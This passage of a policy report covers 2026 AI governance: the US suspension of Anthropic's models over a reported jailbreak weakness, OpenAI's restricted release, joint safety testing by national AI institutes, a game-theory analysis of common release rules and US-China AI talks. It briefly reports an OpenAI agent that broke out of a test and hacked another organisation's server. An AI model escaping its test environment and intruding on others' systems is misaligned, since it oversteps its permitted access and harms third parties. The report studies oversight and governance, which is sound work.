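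Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and gave users only what they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results that had alarmed officials. It argued that if one narrow weakness justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model.

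The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government may have had secret evidence. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about Fable.

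In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements can be true, since CAISI may have reached that opinion only after the order, or its superiors may have thought strong safeguards insufficient for such a capable model.

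Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controls on models that add something new to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic measured what the reported weakness had given users and found nothing new. An administration official told Axios that rival models were not considered threats because they did not surpass Mythos, which is a judgement about the ability behind the safeguards. If that ability is unique, even a small hole in the safeguards could be reason to worry about larger ones. But Anthropic thought perfect safeguards were probably impossible, so this reasoning would let officials recall any model of that class at any time.

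Others suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the June order by writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Sacks denied any connection. Hegseth's approval doesn't show why Lutnick acted, but the letter gave no reasons, so outsiders couldn't rule out retaliation.

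### Testers, customers and allies

The tests before the launch gave Anthropic no legal right to keep its models on sale, because neither AISI nor CAISI can approve a model. The government's silence about the planned release also did not bind it three days later. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not require the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. A single department could therefore overturn the result of months of testing without publishing contrary test results.

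Foreign users had even less protection, because only Anthropic could apply for a licence and only American officials could grant one. The letter made no exception for allies, so as written it covered AISI's own testers, who had worked on Fable 5's safeguards a few weeks earlier. According to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026), the letter could also stop Anthropic's employees in Canada and Britain from using the company's best models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found it absurd that a government willing to export advanced chips to China would ban the British from using American models.

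Cyber Security News reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", but the Commission had no part in the decision. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. The order did limited practical damage because Anthropic's older models stayed available and few customers could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would do far more harm. Hospitals and banks could protect themselves by keeping a second supplier in another country or an open-weight model on their own servers.

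### The terms of the return

The suspension was first eased on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. The annex listed over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first, while Fable 5, which had caused the alarm, remained suspended. Officials could check a list of organisations far more easily than the whole public.

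The second letter exempted those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement. Large American power companies and banks employ foreign citizens, and it would be hard to keep them from using a tool that their colleagues use. Neither model was limited to Americans at any point in the three-week dispute. The shutdown applied to everyone, and the service that followed was for approved employers, including their foreign staff.

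On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming and sends them to an older model. International partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

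Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. A company could reasonably offer all this without pressure, and Anthropic had worked with American testers for almost two years, but it now knew that the government could shut off its best product again.

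It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If such a scale had existed in June, officials and companies could at least have argued about the same four things. The government would still have had to decide what score justifies a recall, and Hoefer notes that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to any consequence.

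### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only as a preview for a small group of partners, after sharing their names with the government. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked for the limit, according to Quartz (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

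| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before public release |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first; over 100 American organisations for Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 partners |
| Time until public access | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol |
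| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the controls after Anthropic made commitments | The administration approved a broad release |

The restriction was much less disruptive because OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had. The company could also plan for it, and used the preview for more testing. It could legally have refused, because the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary framework, under which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

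How free OpenAI felt is harder to judge. Altman discussed the launch with Lutnick on 24 June, twelve days after the letter to Anthropic. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source as saying that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that letter, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its cooperation. OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next company come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not use the voluntary route.

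Quartz (2026) later reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The White House again relied on a request in September, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Some members of Congress wanted a firmer legal basis for shutting models down. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July. They were responding to an OpenAI agent that had broken out of a test and hacked another company, which a check on users' nationality would not have prevented.

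## How the institutes work together across borders

The British and American institutes had been working together for more than two years when the White House restricted AISI's access to new American models in September 2026. Both also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members compare testing methods and have tested several models together, but membership does not give them a right to see another country's models.

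### From Seoul to San Diego

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes, though several of them, including Canada, France and Australia, had not yet founded one. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the signatories wanted "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical work, meaning that the institutes would divide up the work and be able to use each other's methods.

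The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from the group's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably also played a part, since the British and American governments had already taken "safety" out of their institutes' names. The American institute's consortium of companies and universities later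 dropped the word too, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The British and American governments describe the Network's purpose differently. British ministers talk about public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests".

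Given that aim, Washington would be unlikely to welcome China into the Network. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and has its own AI Safety and Development Association, but it is not a member. Members can test Chinese open-weight models once they are public, but they have no Chinese colleague in the group who could warn them about a model before its release or explain how its developer tested it.

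India has still not joined the Network, though it announced its own institute two months after the Network first met and hosted the February 2026 summit where the members planned to meet. China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, so a practice that the Network calls internationally recognised may have had no input from the countries where it will have much of its effect.

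### Three joint tests

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Several open models and at least one closed model, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 in the tests of fraud and leaks |
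| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Refusing harmful requests; hacking | Agents handling fraud and private data; hacking |

The first exercise was a trial run in which American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same open model the same public tests and compared their scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on school mathematics problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9% and the American one 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and records of the runs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final number in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

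A reading test produced a larger gap that nobody could attribute to a bug. The American testers scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3, on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. The Americans had refined their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others used basic instructions. The British and American margins of error were less than half a point, but they account only for chance, not for the testers' choices. If a law had set a limit of 80 points, the same model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean ones.

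For the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts to find out whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, and speakers of each language judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average one model answered acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, and their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers.

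The institutes also had a third model grade the answers, because human grading is slow. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The human graders also had difficulties, some of them legal. The Canadian testers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it could not test there whether a model respects copyright.

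Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, using a public benchmark and one that France had developed. This time the members agreed on their instructions and software in advance. They spent less time reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise, which the Network published when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, tested agents. In one task, an agent had to post messages from a file, and one of the messages contained a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other, well below the rates in the earlier chat tests. Agents could fail by doing something dangerous, but also by refusing a harmless task or misusing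 a tool. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each language had only 156 tasks, so a pass rate of 46% could be about eight points too high or too low by chance.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Few of the changes had much effect. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, because the models had stopped making progress long before they reached it. That result was sound for the models tested, but it doesn't apply to their successors, which can make use of far higher limits.

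Washington did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used the American institute's version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

The members' roles in these exercises were very unequal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise, and the leaders always ran the main tests themselves. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them by its own method. Neither Kenya nor Canada appears to have run a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues therefore doubt that national wealth alone explains who does what, and they caution that a report may have left out some of a member's work.

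Their study also found that the automated graders in the third exercise disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya could check the Kiswahili results with its own staff, but no Indian institute took part, and one might have helped to correct the grading in Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

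### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start;
- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
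- check their results for errors, for example by reading records of the runs;
- report each evaluation separately;
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them;
- state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic;
- consider other languages and cultures.

The questions the members left open have more practical consequences than these points, which few scientists would dispute. The members had not agreed on whether each test should be based on an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first with limited money, or which findings to keep secret. They also had not decided how closely evaluators should follow a common report template, or how to test a whole product rather than just the model inside it.

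The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in July 2026, when its members met again in Seoul. The guidance addresses the problem behind the three reading scores of 2024. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way, but they may give models different instructions to find out the most each model can do. They should record every change and its effect.

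Evaluators should also keep the questions they use to improve their instructions separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may choose instructions that happen to suit the test, and the score will be too high. The guidance suggests using a few questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split can make the score less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might have 47 left for the final score, and a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with 7 for the full set. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and allows a smaller share for tuning when there are many questions.

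The document covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out jailbreak testing, agents, trials with human volunteers, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. It could help a private firm run a good question-and-answer test, but it has little about the tests that matter most to a government worried about hacking or biological weapons. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will work on agents next.

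Individual institutes have also published answers to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole products, and the French institute advised evaluators with little money to start with the decision their results will inform. The Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible while withholding dangerous data sets and details of jailbreaks.

### Agreements between pairs of countries

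Governments have shared unreleased models through bilateral arrangements rather than through the Network. In April 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed an agreement for their institutes to develop common methods, test at least one public model together and consider exchanging staff. In August the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to models before their release. It planned to work with the British institute on its feedback to the companies.

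That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran separate but complementary tests of its biological knowledge, hacking and software development skills, and safeguards, and both found that publicly known jailbreaks often defeated the safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1, which did about as well at hacking as earlier models but solved several more cryptography problems. The institutes published their reports on both models after the models were released, but the companies had received the findings earlier.

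Two governments had examined the same unreleased model and told its developer what they found. They could do this because both developers had agreed and the US government did not object. Britain also signed AI safety agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024, but neither country had comparable developers whose models it could offer for testing.

In September 2025 the British and American governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, promising closer work between AISI and CAISI on measurement and staff exchanges. The American government suspended the deal that December in a trade dispute, but the institutes kept working together. In 2026 they published a paper on how to analyse the records of test runs, and in July they jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. Neither project required an American company to show an unreleased model to a foreign government, the kind of sharing that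 the White House interrupted two months later.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises published research and does not recommend policies. Thirty countries, including China and India, nominated members of the advisory panel for the first full report, which is more countries than the Network includes.

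A shared summary lets officials from different countries debate policy without first agreeing on the evidence. The 2026 report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, finds growing agreement among governments and experts that this gap must be closed, even though the EU, China and the United States regulate AI differently. But the report relies mostly on published research, so it would not include an institute's secret finding about an unreleased model. It also takes many months to write and can miss several new models in that time.

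The United Nations now also has a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment in July 2026. Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, complains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that such efforts have mostly proceeded in isolation. She wants the Network's institutes to work with the UN panel on what to measure and how. This would give countries outside the Network some influence on its methods. It might also make the Network slower and more political, since all 193 UN members voted to create the panel and would take an interest in its work.

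### What the Network cannot do, and why it has lasted

The Network has no shared access to unreleased models, and its first two exercises used models that anyone could download. In most cases, an institute that wants to see a closed model early must ask the developer, and the developer's own government can intervene, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed. The members therefore depend on the United States for early access to closed frontier models and on Chinese companies for the leading open models, which they usually see only when the public does.

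The published agreements also do not oblige any member to tell the others what it finds. Even an institute that wants to share a result may be unable to, because AISI and CAISI both work with security agencies and some of their results would help an attacker. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, so they have an established way to pass on such a result. The other six members are outside that alliance. Members would probably share a dangerous finding with a few close allies, if anyone, and use the whole Network to discuss how to write better test reports.

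Differences in money and staff also limit what the members can do together. AISI is several times the size of Japan's institute. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has, on the public record, a permanent team but no computing power of its own for tests. Yet Singapore led part of each of the three exercises on about a tenth of AISI's budget. A small institute can evidently do a lot if its government wants it to and it has the computers to run the models.

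The Network may well have survived because it decides so little. Donald Trump took office two months after its first meeting. His administration renamed the American institute, told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation and stayed out of the third exercise. But the administration did not leave the Network, and the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. Membership had no downside for the administration, since no other member could use the Network to restrict an American company. If the Network had been able to set limits on models, the administration would have had a strong reason to leave.

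The Network has survived, but its work has narrowed. It published three joint exercises in its first eight months, and Adan and colleagues found no later ones up to October 2026. Since then it has mainly produced guidance and held meetings, which require less of members than joint testing. Dropping "safety" from its name may have helped keep the United States in the Network, but it also fits this narrower programme.

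The practical experience of joint testing could still be valuable if governments ever want to accept each other's test results. In 2024, three friendly institutes had to share their code and read the records together to find out why their results on school mathematics differed. They met weekly, were testing a public model and had nothing at stake. Governments that first tried this during a dispute over a dangerous model would have much less time, and at least one of them might have a reason to prefer its own result.

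## Why governments might accept or refuse common deployment rules

A government that accepts common rules for releasing AI models gives up some sales and speed in the hope that other countries' models will do it less harm. Whether the bargain is worth making depends on what the other governments do. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, shows two ways the bargain can fail.

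### A two-country example

Suppose two countries have AI developers, and each country chooses strict or lax release rules. A lax country gains 3 from sales and faster progress. In case A, each lax country also causes a harm of 2 to itself and 2 to the other country. In case B, each country suffers a harm of 4 whether one or both are lax.

| | Both strict | One strict, one lax | Both lax |
|---|---|---|---|
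| Case A | 0 each | Lax country 1, strict country −2 | −1 each |
| Case B | 0 each | Lax country −1, strict country −4 | −1 each |

In case A, a country does better by being lax whatever the other does. A lax country gets 1 instead of 0 if the other is strict, and −1 instead of −2 if the other is lax. Both therefore choose lax rules and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Fraud and everyday hacking are roughly like this, because each new source of help for criminals adds to the damage.

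In case B, a country that expects the other to be strict should be strict too, since 0 is better than −1. But if the other is lax, the harm happens anyway, and the strict country gets −4 instead of −1. If *p* is the chance that the other country is strict, strict rules give an expected −4(1 − *p*) and lax rules always give −1, so strict rules are better only if *p* is above 75%. Both countries do best when both are strict, but each has to trust the other to be strict. An engineered pandemic would be closer to this case, because one badly protected model could be enough to cause it.

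Case A requires sanctions. A penalty of more than 1 outweighs the gain from being lax, but if inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2. Verification makes the penalty possible but does not prevent cheating by itself, since a country that is certain its rival is strict still gains by cheating. If the two countries choose again every year, each can also punish the other by becoming lax. A country that cheats then gains 1 once but, if the other notices, loses 1 in every later year.

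In case B, verification could be enough without a penalty. If inspections raise a country's confidence that its rival will comply from 60% to 90%, strict rules become its better choice. A penalty would still help by lowering the confidence required, to 50% for a penalty of 1.

The example treats the harm as known, but governments have to estimate it. A harm of 4 could stand for a 4% chance of a disaster with a harm of 100. A government that puts the chance at 2% would expect a harm of 2. In case B, it would then expect to gain 1 by being lax whatever its rival did, and would see no need for a common rule. Two governments can therefore disagree about a rule because they disagree about the danger. Shared test results could narrow that disagreement, although tests measure what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is.

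The two countries are also identical, unlike real ones. If being lax earned one of them 5 in case B, it would be better off lax even after counting the harm. A government may also care how its losses compare with its rival's, and in case B a country that is lax alone loses 1 while its rival loses 4. Trust is harder with more countries. If ten other countries are each 97% likely to be strict, independently of one another, there is about a 74% chance that all ten will be, just under the 75% needed.

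The example also leaves out the companies. Developers release models, and a government can sincerely choose strict rules and then fail to enforce them.

### What governments and developers have asked for

A country without frontier developers does not earn the 3 but still suffers the harm. In case A, when both of the other countries are lax, it loses 4 and they lose only 1 each. It should therefore be the most eager for common rules, unless strict rules would also deprive it of models it wants to use.

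Britain is close to this position, although Google DeepMind is based in London. At the United Nations in September 2026, Andy Burnham told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards", Business Standard reports. He said this would help innovation as well as security, and hoped that Britain could act as an honest broker between other nations. In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he also rejected a future in which Britain depends on technologies "it cannot understand or control", and promised support for British AI and hardware. Ministers are evidently preparing in case no common rules appear.

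Donald Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme" when Burnham raised it. A few days later, after a visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States led China by one to two years and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

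That is a coherent position for a country that expects to gain more than its rival from being lax, but it depends on the US lead being as long as Trump thinks. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by months on the available tests, and a shorter lead gives Washington more reason to want limits on Chinese releases too. Trump's refusal to "open it up" also rules out most kinds of verification, which case B needs.

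The European Union already has binding rules for anyone who sells a frontier model in Europe, so similar rules elsewhere would cost its companies little and remove a disadvantage they face. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would ask AI companies to consider slowing development, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Such a request is much weaker than the Commission's powers over models sold in Europe, but it can cover models that are not on the market.

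China's government has expressed more support for rules agreed between states. In May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, later said the two governments could discuss a common scale for grading risks, a procedure for reporting incidents, and a bigger role for other countries, as reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The account wanted the procedure to include deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

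Chinese officials are much less keen on a slowdown. Reporter.gr notes that China has treated American companies' calls for one with suspicion. A country that is behind has reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the companies that are ahead.

Some countries that use frontier models also control something the models' developers need. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes machines for manufacturing chips. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly supported international rules for military AI, with a role for the United Nations. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill that would further restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and said his country should decide its own export controls. His government evidently wants common rules but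 doesn't want Washington to set them for everyone.

AI developers disagree about slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry might need to do so, after one of the company's researchers resigned with a warning about AI's dangers. He proposed, among other things, that companies and countries plan a slowdown together, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Coordination matters most because a company that slows down alone in a situation like case A loses customers. The proposal also suits Anthropic, which is among the leaders, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

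Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticised the call, saying that each company should test its own products and hold back any that are not safe enough, and that Nvidia has always done so. This works best when the harm falls on the company's customers, who can take their business elsewhere. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian agency's server, the harm fell on an agency that was not buying the model, which was not a product.

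### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said at the time that a main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is a good subject for first talks, because neither government falls behind the other by doing it.

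China and the United States held their first exchange on AI in September, during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the exchange produced an agreement to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a promise to meet again before the end of the year. Trump and Xi confirmed both at their Washington summit later that month.

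The United States and China also had to settle what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The White House announced the US-China AI incident channel without a starting date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end.

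Even a basic channel could be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher also quoted in The Straits Times, imagines an AI agent getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and neither government being able to convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. But governments can use a channel to report an incident only if they know about it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done in Australia, during which American officials would have had nothing to report.

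Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that after the meeting, on 20 November, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had instead agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". The commitment Bessent described is much broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

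China's foreign ministry gave a more cautious account. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, it wrote that both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, or whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the overall operation.

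UDN reported that the next formal round would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published a result. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. The public results of three summits and at least one formal exchange contain no rule about releasing a model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

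The talks have at least survived a serious quarrel. In November, the United States introduced new limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry said they violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Because the AI dialogue is held within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it. This arrangement also gives each government something to withhold if the other breaks a promise, which is the kind of penalty case A requires.

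### The royal meetings and the G20

Britain has also tried to bring companies and governments together through King Charles III. On 17 September he met AI executives, including Huang, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sarah Friar of OpenAI, at Dumfries House in Scotland and asked them to consider what principles should guide the technology's development. Reporter.gr adds that the guests included a Vatican adviser and the head of a Chinese expert committee on AI governance, so the meeting was not exclusively Western.

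The second meeting took place at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present. At the meeting, the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts international discussions, published ten principles drawn up after the first meeting. The principles state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that people must always remain in control of it, according to The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). They also call on developers to address possible "existential risks" and say that AI should create fulfilling work.

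Nvidia and Anthropic could both welcome principles this general while disagreeing about whether to slow down. The word "safe" doesn't much help a developer decide whether it may release a particular model, because each company already defines the word for itself. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey thought Britain could hold such meetings partly because it isn't competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI. For the same reason, Britain has few ways to reward or punish either country.

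Britain will have another opportunity when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to Reporter.gr, it hopes to build a wider consensus on how to regulate AI that year, and Burnham has already called for an agreement among the members. As president, Britain will set the agenda for a group that includes the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union. But the group's declarations are not legally binding, and they need every member's consent, so Trump could block any text he considered a globalist scheme. Before Britain's presidency, he and Xi are due to meet at the American-hosted G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports.

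### Objections to common rules

Rules can protect whoever is ahead when they take effect. Chinese officials worry that common rules would preserve the American lead, as an equal slowdown for everyone would. Trump has the opposite worry, that rules would let China catch up with the United States, and a ceiling on the most capable models would do that. A requirement to pass certain tests before release does neither, because it applies in the same way to every developer that reaches a given level of capability.

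Small companies also object that the cost of testing falls hardest on them. If testing a model cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. To reduce this burden, governments can exempt less capable models and have public institutes do the testing at no charge. It is harder to keep the leading companies from shaping the tests in their own favor, because they employ many of the people who know how to write such tests.

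Delay also does harm, including to safety, because the same model can help a hospital find the holes in its network before an attacker does. A short test before release need not do much harm. In the summer of 2026, the American government's restrictions delayed public access to GPT-5.6 Sol by 13 days. Governments could also let defenders use a model while everyone else waits. How much that helps depends on how fast the defenders can repair what they find. Narayan said in October that the British government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time to fix weaknesses from 50 days to eight. With a four-week head start, an organisation that needs eight days for a repair would finish before the model came out, but one that needs 50 would still be exposed.

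This reply doesn't cover a long or open-ended slowdown of the kind some developers have proposed. Such a slowdown would postpone medical and scientific uses as well as dangerous ones, and its supporters need to show that the danger is large enough to justify the delay.

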